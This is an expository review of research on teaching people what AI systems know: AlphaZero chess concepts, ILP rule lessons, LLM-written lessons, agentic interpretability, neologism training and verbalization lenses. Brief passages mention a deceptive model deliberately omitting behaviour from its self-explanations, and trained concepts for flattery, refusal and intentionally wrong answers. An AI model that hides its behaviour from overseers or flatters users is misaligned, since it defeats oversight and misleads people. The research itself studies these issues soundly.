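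The novelty score is a weak guide to what people know. It depends on how AlphaZero's network represents the moves that grandmasters have played, and grandmasters understand many ideas that they seldom get to play. A concept also passes with any positive difference, however small, provided it holds for every k. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about novelty in chess, since almost any complex new concept will be related to old ones such as the sacrifice. It is safer to call the surviving concepts unusual in human games than to call them unknown to people.

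### Four grandmasters take the test

The learners were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play for the work on probes.

In the first phase, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations but no explanation in words. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and never told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, thirteen in all. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

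| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The last grandmaster's result is slightly uncertain. The 2025 version lists 7 of 15 puzzles but a gain of only six percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 and the 44 percent in the 2023 version. The one-puzzle difference in the total changes little.

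All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a net gain of eleven puzzles, it cannot be lower than about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice that minimum. But if we count only rises and falls, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about one time in nine. The scores probably reflect a real improvement, though its size is very uncertain.

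### Would other puzzles have worked as well?

The test with grandmasters had no comparison group. A fair one would have studied the same number of AlphaZero's positions and solutions for the same time, but with positions picked at random rather than for a shared concept. Schut and colleagues made this comparison with neural networks as the students but not with the grandmasters, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the selected concepts and how much would have come from studying any dozen of AlphaZero's puzzles.

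Schut and colleagues raise a related possibility, that the lesson may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They add that players at this level routinely look for such moves anyway, so they should be harder to prime than weaker players. That is reasonable, but the first grandmaster went from no correct answers to five, and a player who has just seen twelve surprising solutions has good reason to distrust the obvious move in the next puzzle.

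The test could not show whether players had learned when the concept applies or had merely learned to distrust natural moves, because every puzzle was a prototype. It needed similar-looking positions where the natural move was best, since only players who had merely learned to distrust natural moves would do worse on those after the lesson.

The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty between phases. They were divided at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, one or two easy ones could produce the whole gain for that concept. Giving half the players the third-phase puzzles first would have helped to cancel out any difference in difficulty. Schut and colleagues list puzzle difficulty, differences in how teachable the concepts are, and the players' tendency to overthink as possible confounders.

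The grandmasters clearly came to agree with AlphaZero more often, but the test did not separately measure whether they played better chess. They may have, since AlphaZero is much stronger than they are. Under the scoring rule, a grandmaster who found a different move of equal strength got no credit, whereas the index that Shin and colleagues used for Go would have given such a move full marks.

Schut and colleagues report no later test, so their study cannot show whether the gain lasted. They call it preliminary and present it as a proof of concept. They gave the players a fixed amount of time, and suggest that people might learn more with unlimited time and a chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero.

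Some of these problems are hard to avoid because there are so few suitable learners, but adding a comparison would not require more people. Each grandmaster could study prototypes for some concepts and random AlphaZero positions for the rest, then take a test on all the concepts. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, so outside researchers cannot repeat the extraction on the same network. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the human test, so anyone who can recruit strong players could rerun that test with a comparison group.

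### One concept learned, one missed

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a particular concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles before the lesson, the grandmaster had to choose White's ninth move and picked 9.Be3, which puts the bishop on a good central square, as textbooks advise. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

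The two move orders lead to the same position, except that Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7. A few moves later in AlphaZero's main line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but the same sacrifice loses with the pawn on h7, so comparing the two positions can help show whether a player understands the idea or is only copying it.

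In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2. This quiet queen move prepares, among other things, a pawn sacrifice on b4 several moves later, even though the pawn helps shelter White's king. The grandmaster called 21.Qd2 useful but described the idea of the pawn advance as "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the two puzzles as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They concede that the link between the puzzles may not be obvious and that their description may miss some of the concept's depth. A player can follow each solution without being able to state the idea that connects them, so the two extra correct answers are at most evidence of a skill.

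The 2023 version also describes a concept that the grandmaster who studied it did not learn. The concept favours space, the room a player's pieces have to move, over material. White's key moves in the two example puzzles are the pawn advances 33.g4 and 18.a4. Chess players learn to count material in their first lessons, and Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero gives it less weight than people do. Four worked examples may not be enough to overcome that habit. But the 9.Bg5 puzzle involves giving up a queen, so reluctance to give up material cannot be the whole explanation. It may be harder to judge how much space is worth a given amount of material, because a player would have to do so anew in every position.

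### A missing concept or a missed calculation?

The grandmasters may already have known the concepts. In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the Lichess blogger points out that strong players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss one critical move later in the line. Provoking a weakness in the opponent's pawns is a familiar idea. The blogger also gives a more ordinary reason for 9.Bg5. Black's natural plan of advancing another pawn to f5 is less effective once there is a pawn on h6. A grandmaster might have considered 9.Bg5 and rejected it because the queen sacrifice was too far ahead to see or the benefits seemed too small.

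If so, AlphaZero's advantage in these puzzles came from calculation rather than the new knowledge or ways of reasoning that Schut and colleagues were looking for. A short lesson probably didn't make four world-class players better at calculating. But it could have encouraged them to calculate strange moves for longer before rejecting them, which would raise their scores without teaching them a new concept.

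The grandmasters' notes could help settle this, because at each stage they wrote down how they had reached their answers. A player who never mentioned 9.Bg5 probably lacked the idea, while one who considered and rejected it probably miscalculated or weighed it differently. For privacy reasons, Schut and colleagues published only selected comments, not the individual solutions. In those comments, the players call some ideas new and others hard to spot. Calling an idea new suggests the player lacked it, but a player could also call a familiar idea hard to spot.

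### Putting a concept into words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples because a new concept may need a word that does not yet exist, and a poor description could mislead the learner. They still tried to relate the 9.Bg5 concept to familiar ones by building a graph, using vectors for named concepts such as space and the recapture of pieces. The link between two concepts in the graph depends on how strongly they are related and how often they occur together.

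The 9.Bg5 concept had a positive link to White's space and a negative link from it. Schut and colleagues take this to mean that the plan tends to gain space and is more likely when White already has little. Links to recapture suggested that the plan may win material back later. These links give a person some help in grasping the concept, but a player could not find 9.Bg5 from the words "space" and "recapture". This approach also describes the machine's knowledge in terms of what people already know, a habit that Schut and colleagues criticise in earlier research.

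Later work has tried to find many such features at once. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method to Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The contrastive version again compares a good line of play with a worse one, and favours features that distinguish the two. The researchers then interpret the features and sort them into a taxonomy. Because the dictionary is learned from many positions, its features are less likely to reflect quirks of a single position than a vector fitted to one search. Leela is also open source, so other researchers can examine the same network and check whether a feature has been labelled correctly.

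## Do written rules taken from a machine make people better at a task?

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody could state AlphaZero's concepts in words. Some learning programs do produce statements that a person can read. In inductive logic programming, or ILP, a program receives examples and some background facts, then searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. From a family tree and a few pairs of relatives, for instance, it can learn what makes one person another's grandparent. One of the rules it needs is

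p(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), father(Z, Y).

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and". So X is p of Y if X is the father of some person Z, and Z is the father of Y. Three more rules cover the other combinations of fathers and mothers. The survey *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) argues that people can easily read such rules because logic resembles natural language.

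ILP is in the strong grade of Michie's scheme because it produces written rules. Since 2016, researchers at Imperial College London, the University of Bamberg and elsewhere have run experiments to test whether it also reaches the ultra-strong grade, which requires that people learn more from the rules than from the examples alone.

### A rule that students could not find for themselves

To test the ultra-strong criterion, Muggleton and colleagues recruited 43 cognitive science students who had already learned Prolog, the programming language the rules are written in. The task was to work out the grandparent relation, disguised as a chemistry problem. In one group, 22 students first studied the examples and tried to find the rule. Thirteen wrote down an attempt, and only one got it right. The group then answered seven questions about new cases, saw the rules that the ILP program Metagol had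 learned, and took a second test of the same kind.

Excluding the student who had found the rule, the group averaged 1.76 correct answers from the examples and 5.24 after seeing the rules. Practice could explain some of that gain, but the other 21 students, who did an unrelated task instead of the first test, still averaged 4.33 after seeing the rules, well above the first group's 1.76.

The starting score of 1.76 is oddly low, because five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, and random guessing on those would give about 2.5 correct answers. Students in another experiment in the same paper could answer "don't know". If students could also do so here and many did, the gap between 1.76 and 4.33 partly reflects greater willingness to answer.

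The students may also have been able to see the rules during the second chemistry test. The paper does not say, but in the other experiment the rules stayed on the screen while people answered. If the students could see the rules, their scores show only that they could apply a rule in front of them, not that they had learned it.

Even students who know Prolog can struggle with a short rule. In the other experiment, 78 students read rules for four family relations, including ancestor. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of an ancestor of Y. The rule is short, but readers have to apply it again for each generation. Only 32 of the 78 recognised the ancestor relation. They averaged 5.75 correct answers out of seven, while the 39 who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.08.

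### Explanations that left people worse off

Ai and colleagues switched from classifying cases to choosing moves in a game. They first tried to teach people noughts and crosses, but found no consistent benefit among university students, school pupils or online workers. Many adults already played it well, so the researchers disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island, or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set matches a line in noughts and crosses, but the lines are no longer visible.

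An ILP program called MIPlain learned how the first player can win in one, two or three moves. Its rules rely on the idea of a pair, which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is still empty. In plain words, they are:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can play the win in two.

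The second rule works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs.

The main comparison involved 58 online workers, chosen from 90 because their scores on a first test were close to average. Everyone answered fifteen questions before the training and fifteen afterwards, five for each length of win. During training, everyone chose between two moves in each of nine positions and then learned which was correct. Half also saw text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, explaining why one move worked and the other failed.

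The explanations made no difference to wins in one move. For wins in two moves, people who saw the explanations did better than the self-taught group (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, the two groups had similar scores before the lesson, but the scores of those who saw explanations fell afterwards (p = 0.005). The researchers also ran the experiment with students, but the self-taught group had only two people in the final comparison, so the result is weak evidence.

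Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to describe the strategy behind their moves. Online workers who had seen the explanations described wins in two well in only 2 of 37 answers, compared with 1 of 33 for those who had taught themselves. Nobody in any group described the win in three well. So a written rule can improve people's play even if most of them can't state it afterwards.

### The cognitive window

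To explain these results, Ai and colleagues proposed the cognitive window, which sets two bounds on a useful explanation.

The first bound concerns learning the rule. They assume that a learner has to search for the right rule among all the possible rules of that size, even with an explanation to help. The number of possibilities is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of clauses, or separate if-statements, in the rule. The other letters describe what a clause can look like: m is the number of templates it can follow, p is the number of basic terms available, and j is the largest number of conditions it can contain. In the Island Game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. There are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. If there are more possibilities than a group of people can search,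 the theory predicts that the explanation will do harm, because people will pick up only part of the rule.

The second bound concerns the mental effort of using the rule, which Ai and colleagues estimate by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. A noughts and crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board as a whole. Working out a single move requires 34, which covers the question, the boards before and after the move, and the answer. An explanation can help only if following it takes less effort than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game.

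The rule for winning in two moves falls inside the window because it has only two clauses and saves work, letting the player count pairs instead of imagining every reply. The rule for winning in three moves also saves work, so it meets the second bound, but its seven clauses, which include the win-in-two rule, are too many for the first. A player who remembers only the instruction to make one pair may choose a pair that leaves no good continuation once the opponent blocks it. The rule for winning in one move is short enough but saves no effort, since anyone who knows the game already looks for a move that completes a line.

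The theory fits the three results, but part of it came from the same experiment. Ai and colleagues used participants' written answers to estimate the limit on rule length as two clauses for online workers and four for students. They used those limits to explain why seven clauses did harm. Positions that take three moves to win are also harder in other ways. A stronger test would set the limit in advance, then teach new rules just within and just over it.

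### Teaching the parts first

If a rule is too long to learn at once, it may help to teach part of it first. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, a method for putting items in order by starting with single items and repeatedly merging short ordered rows into longer ones. To merge two rows, a person compares their first items, takes the smaller one, and repeats. For example, the numbers 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 first become three ordered pairs, 4 6, 2 5 and 1 3. Merging the first two pairs gives 2 4 5 6, and merging that with 1 3 gives 1 2 3 4 5 6.

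An ILP program needs five clauses to describe sorting, or three if it has already learned to merge. The researchers expected people to benefit in the same way from learning to merge first. Their participants arranged pieces of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. Half learned to merge before they practised sorting, and the other half did the reverse. Some participants in each half also saw explanations of merging based on the machine's rules.

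The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average, about 20 in each of the four groups. They graded each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one. People who had learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. For merging, this was expected under the cognitive window, because the machine's rule was no easier to carry out than the simplest possible solution. But with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

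Forgetting may also explain part of the effect of order. Everyone took the sorting test last. Those who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while those who learned sorting first had since worked on merging, and may have done worse partly because they had forgotten some of what they learned. A group that spent the same interval on an unrelated task would have helped to separate the two explanations.

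Ai, Langer and colleagues also matched the sequences in which people compared pieces of fruit to known sorting algorithms. They conclude that people taught in the better order rediscovered methods that divide a problem into smaller ones, and that explanations helped some of them adopt better strategies. The evidence that people rediscovered merge sort is weak. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the share of sorting attempts that resembled merge sort rose from 2.5 percent in training to 10 percent in the test. That is about 16 of 160 attempts, which two people could produce by using the method every time. Among those who also saw explanations, the share in the test was only 2.5 percent, though more of their attempts resembled quicksort, another method that divides the problem.

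### Lessons written by language models

In the earlier studies, researchers had to turn the machine's rules into readable lessons by hand, which takes an expert's time for each new subject. The 2025 paper *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether language models could write these lessons instead, using the task of finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible.

The best first test divides the possible faults most evenly. If any one of eight parts could be broken, a test that splits them into two groups of four always leaves four suspects, while a test that separates one from the other seven usually leaves seven. In information theory, the first test provides 1 bit of information on average and the second about 0.54. The researchers scored people's choices on this scale, adjusted so that the best available test always earned 1.

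An inductive logic programming (ILP) system learned the strategy as a set of short programs. Two language models that specialise in code described the programs in English, and a third, more general model combined the descriptions into lessons. Three models then graded the lessons, and the researchers checked the top quarter for errors before choosing one for each of three training tasks. The language models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might do better.

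The trial had 144 participants after exclusions. Forty learned by themselves, 62 studied the language models' lessons, and 42 studied short explanations by human experts. All three groups received feedback during training. They then chose the first test in 15 new problems: five about electrical circuits, five about blocked water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list problems measured whether people could apply the strategy to a new subject.

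The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The experts' explanations did not clearly benefit the participants as a whole either, so the strategy itself may have been hard to teach.

The researchers also looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial. On the circuit problems, those given expert explanations did much better than the self-taught, by about one standard deviation (p = 0.046), while the language models' lessons again gave no advantage. The result is a good reason to run another study, but it is weak evidence because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and tried several subgroups. Also, if the first trial was one of the fifteen test problems, it came after the lesson, so it would not be a clean measure of prior ability.

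The researchers blame the length and complexity of the lessons. The experts took 38 words to explain how to choose between tests. They told people to compare the sizes of the two groups and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version took about 300 words and introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder". Readers have to remember the names before they get to the simple idea behind all four tools. The lesson also tells people to use the Circuit Divider without explaining how to divide a circuit.

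One of the lessons also appears to be wrong. In the experiment, a person tests a circuit by adding power at some point. If the bulb lights up, every part between that point and the bulb must be working. But according to the language model's lesson on dividing the circuit, a part between them could still be faulty if it also draws power from elsewhere. The researchers chose this lesson because they judged it correct. If it misled people, shortening it would not have been enough.

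The language models' grades were a poor guide to what helps people learn. The researchers also used their method to write new explanations for the game and sorting tasks, and the grading models rated these above the handwritten ones from the earlier studies, even though one of the handwritten ones had helped people win in two moves. The models' instructions to reward depth and detail may have favoured long answers. The models also gave scores of 6, 8 and 9 to a rejected lesson that the researchers considered fundamentally mistaken.

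### Teaching people how to plan

In another line of research, led by the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder, people learn strategies for deciding what to think about. In a typical task, a person plans a route through a network of places, each with a hidden gain or loss that can be revealed for a small fee. Revealing everything would cost too much, so a good planner has to know where to look first and when to stop. A computer can calculate a strategy that balances the value of the information against its cost. For example, if the largest gains and losses lie at the end of the route, the planner should inspect the possible destinations first and work backwards.

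In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built an automatic tutor that gives people feedback on what they choose to inspect and on the route they take. Practice with the tutor worked better than conventional training, and the benefit lasted and carried over to a harder task. This result is closer to knowledge transfer than improvement on the training task alone would be.

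Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, converted computed strategies into flowcharts, which improved people's planning in three kinds of problem. A flowchart is a decision aid, so better decisions with one in view do not show that people could make them without it. An advantage of the tutor is that people practise the strategy until they can use it alone.

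### Small tasks with known answers

Nearly all the ILP experiments, including the one on grandparents, taught people something the researchers could have explained without a machine. This made the experiments possible, because the researchers could check whether the lessons and answers were right. But it also meant these experiments did not test whether people can learn something no person already knows.

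The researchers also supplied some of the ideas that made the rules short. They gave MIPlain a function that counts pairs, and they introduced the idea of a pair to both groups of learners before the training. The program worked out how to combine pairs into a winning strategy. Without the function, its rules would have had to look ahead through the opponent's replies, and people would have found them harder to use. When experts do not understand a problem, perhaps nobody knows which ideas to supply.

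Larger problems also tend to need longer rules. Ai and colleagues describe early programs that learned decision trees for evaluating chess endgames, but the trees were so complex that chess experts found them hard to understand. A later ILP system limited each definition to about seven clauses, in line with a common estimate of human short-term memory, but it covered only positions very close to the end of the game. In the Island Game, even a seven-clause rule made people play worse. It is an open question whether the ideas that set a superhuman chess program apart from a grandmaster can be written briefly enough for a person to use.

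## Can a language model teach people what it knows by talking to them?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers fixed the lesson in advance. The online workers who learned the Island Game all read the same text about pairs, and the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's solutions with no explanation. The lesson could not change if a learner misunderstood a step, whereas a human tutor would notice the mistake and try another explanation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can hold that kind of conversation, and some researchers hope to use them to teach people what the models have learned.

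### A tutor that keeps track of its student

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, call this idea agentic interpretability. They describe most existing methods as inspective, because a researcher opens up a passive network and examines it, as the teams that studied AlphaZero did. In the agentic approach, the model helps to explain itself. It has three components:

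- Proactive assistance: the model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for a question.
- Multi-turn interaction: the person's understanding grows over a long exchange, in which either side can go back and clear up a confusion.
- A mutual mental model: the model keeps track of what the person knows and has misunderstood, while the person forms a picture of how the model works.

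A model with no information about its listener would have to guess what to explain, and would succeed only by luck or by giving very long answers. A model's information about the listener could be as simple as the fact that they have never heard of gravitational waves, or as detailed as an organised record of everything they have understood or found confusing.

The interpretability researcher Kola Ayonrinde similarly argues for treating interpretability as two-way communication. An explanation has to describe the model accurately and suit the person receiving it, who may need to learn some of the model's concepts before the explanation makes sense.

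Kim and colleagues use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development to decide what to teach next. The zone covers tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with guidance, and Vygotsky held that people learn most from these tasks. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It determines that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then introduces a new concept through puzzles chosen for that player, who can ask questions.

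Such a tutor might have helped the grandmaster who failed to learn AlphaZero's preference for space over material. It could have asked why the grandmaster rejected a pawn advance, and the answer would have shown whether the grandmaster had missed the idea or seen it and disliked its drawbacks. But the talking AlphaZero is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues report no experiment.

One proposed test is whether the learner can predict the model's concept on new cases. The concept is a function, c = f(x, y), where x is the model's input and y is its output. The learner sees a new x, and perhaps y, and makes a guess, ĉ. The more often ĉ matches c, the better the learner has understood the concept. For example, someone who has learned that a model gives flowery answers high ratings should be able to predict how it would rate new answers.

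This test could be harder than the one the grandmasters took, because it can include positions where the concept does not apply. But if a concept applies in only one position out of ten, a person can score 90 percent by always answering "no". A person can also learn to predict a model's preferences without learning anything useful about writing or chess. When nobody can query the concept directly, Kim and colleagues would measure results instead, such as whether a player's rating rises. A higher rating would also be better evidence than a test score that the lesson was worthwhile.

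### What conversation cannot do

Kim and colleagues concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model. The model may leave out important behaviour, and a deceptive one may do so deliberately, so they recommend inspective methods when safety stakes are high. Even an honest model often cannot explain why it does well at some tasks and badly at others. They compare such a model to a native speaker who talks fluently but cannot teach the rules of grammar.

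Evaluation is also difficult because the learner's replies shape the lesson. Two people who start with the same question may have quite different conversations, and even small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Kim and colleagues call this the "human-entangled-in-the-loop" problem and say it makes controlled comparisons exceptionally difficult.

A language model can adapt its teaching to each person, but researchers may still be able to test whether that teaching works. Human tutors also adapt to their pupils, and a researcher can find out whether tutoring works by assigning pupils at random to a tutor or a textbook and comparing their results on the same test. It is much harder to discover which part of the conversation made the difference.

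Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in students while developing a method. But in the 2025 study of circuit faults, language models' ratings of lessons were poor predictors of which ones helped people.

### Inventing words for a model's concepts

A tutor and a pupil need words for what they are discussing, but they may have no word for a concept that only the machine has. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add new words to a language model's vocabulary and train each one to stand for a concept.

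A language model represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues create an embedding for the new word and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They take a question such as "How do I get promoted?", add a request for the kind of answer the new word describes, and pair it with two responses, one that shows the concept and one typical of what the model would normally write. Training adjusts the new embedding so that the word makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The model learns the word's meaning from these examples, without being given a definition.

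The researchers then ask the model what the word means, which they call self-verbalization. They may ask for synonyms, or ask twelve questions and have a stronger model condense the answers into one description. Since the model could be making things up, they also run a plug-in evaluation, in which they replace the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and check whether it changes the model's answers in the same way.

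They tested seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. For each concept they trained a word on 2,100 examples and tried it on 100 new questions. The scores show how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples each method closed:

score = (result − normal answers) / (training examples − normal answers)

Gemma's normal answers, for instance, averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 percent of that gap, which works out to about two sentences per answer.

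| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the longer descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, but they did badly for the frequent use of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the stronger model sometimes described a habit it detected in Gemma's questionnaire answers. If so, part of a description may come from the stronger model, and the scores may overstate Gemma's knowledge of its own word.

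In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a lack answer about how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The request also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it reliably shortens the models' answers but would not suggest brevity to most people.

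Plug-in evaluation therefore shows whether a description works on a model, not whether it would inform a person. The description for wrong answers, for example, scored 127 percent, so it made Gemma's answers even more wrong than the training examples. But it asks for things like a random word, a string of characters or bad spelling. A person who read it would expect gibberish, when the concept was intentionally incorrect answers.

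All seven concepts are also familiar to people already. In a later experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for a less familiar concept: responses to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than to a reference response. With the new word, Gemma produced such responses 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word transferred Gemini's preference to Gemma. To use this method to teach people, researchers would still have to find out whether a person could learn to recognise those responses from Gemma's explanation of the word.

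### How much can a model put into words?

A language model can explain only what it can put into words, and it may never be able to talk about much of what it computes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the part a model can talk about, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to produce a particular word. It measures how a small change to the activations h in a middle layer affects the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. It then averages these effects over 1,000 texts:

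J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)

Multiplying a set of activations by J estimates what they would contribute to the final layer. The model's last step then turns that estimate into a score for every word, which gives a ranked list. The averaging picks out what the model could say in many contexts, not just what it is about to say in this one.

Usually no more than 25 of these word directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that such a small combination can reproduce. It accounts for a small share of the variation in the activations, never more than 10 percent.

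That small share strongly influences what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. It would have answered soccer, but when they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, it answered rugby. They also split the model's representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and used each part separately to swap one concept for another. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent, although the remainder held about 93 percent of the variation and the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size.

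A model may be able to explain more than a tenth of what it knows, because variation in activations doesn't measure knowledge. Much of what lies outside the J-space may be routine work, such as keeping track of grammar. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is encouraging for teaching, because a pupil would most want to hear about the model's reasoning.

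Questions also affect what enters the J-space. The model read a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense. When its task was to continue the passage, it used the right tense, but "past" was not among the lens's top words. When its task was to say when the events took place, "past" appeared while it read the same text. So a model can use knowledge without the name for it being in the J-space, and a learner's question may bring the name in.

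The method reveals less about concepts that have no name. Each direction corresponds to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the basic lens misses concepts that take several items to express. A concept from M − H might show up as a mixture of familiar words or not at all. Neologism learning could in principle supply the missing word, but researchers would first need examples of the concept to train the new word on.

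In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work as outsiders. Their commentary is not a fully independent check, because they had discussed the work at length with one of its authors and the report was still changing partly in response to their questions. The lens readings on open models are public, so others can test the method more easily.

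### Game programs that explain their moves

The strongest game programs produce moves and evaluations, while general language models can explain moves but play much worse. Several teams have tried to combine strong play with explanation. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called LoGos to reason about Go in ordinary sentences. In one example, its reasoning favors R8 over R14 because R14 concentrates on a local battle in the upper right corner.

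LoGos was first trained on ten million positions analysed by KataGo, 100,000 human comments on Go, and examples of reasoning about mathematics and code. It was then rewarded for choosing moves that agreed with KataGo's and for accurately estimating the chance of winning. In 1,000 test positions, the smaller of two versions picked one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.1 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general language model in the comparison, did so 34.3 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues claim that LoGos plays at the level of human professionals. However, the reward depended on the move, the estimate and the format of the answer, so training did not directly encourage true or clear explanations.

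Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, joined a small language model to Leela Chess Zero so that it could read the activations in the chess program's layers. They first taught it to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces would attack a square after a certain move. The finished system, QUEEN, then learned to explain its choices through repeated rounds of training:

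1. The model names three promising moves in a position and writes an explanation of the position that follows each one.
2. Another language model combines the three into an explanation of why one move is best and what is wrong with the others.
3. Stockfish checks the line of play in the new explanation, and the researchers discard it if it is worse than the model's original line.
4. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

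AlphaZero's training followed a similar cycle. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, though the final figure comes from only 32 games. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model from OpenAI, reached 2071.

QUEEN was the stronger player but gave weaker explanations. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, rated how well each system used chess ideas and avoided false claims, giving QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. It may favour its own style, but it also rated Gemini-3.1-Pro above QUEEN, at 3.30. Bhaskar and colleagues think false descriptions of patterns can survive when the system combines explanations, because the check against Stockfish covers only the moves, not the wording of the explanations.

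QUEEN also plays worse than Leela's network alone. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of expressing expert knowledge in language, and call the gap "verbalization debt". But the small language model may limit QUEEN's play for other reasons.

In one experiment from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), language models had to predict the moves that Go players of a given rank would choose. Some models received the top moves of the Go program KataGo as text, while others received its internal activations. The largest models given text correctly predicted 36 percent of mid-level amateurs' moves and 39 percent of strong amateurs' moves, while those given activations predicted 48 and 50 percent. KataGo's activations evidently contain useful information that a list of its moves leaves out. The experiment doesn't rule out conveying that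 information in words, because a list of moves explains very little.

### Do the explanations hold up on new positions?

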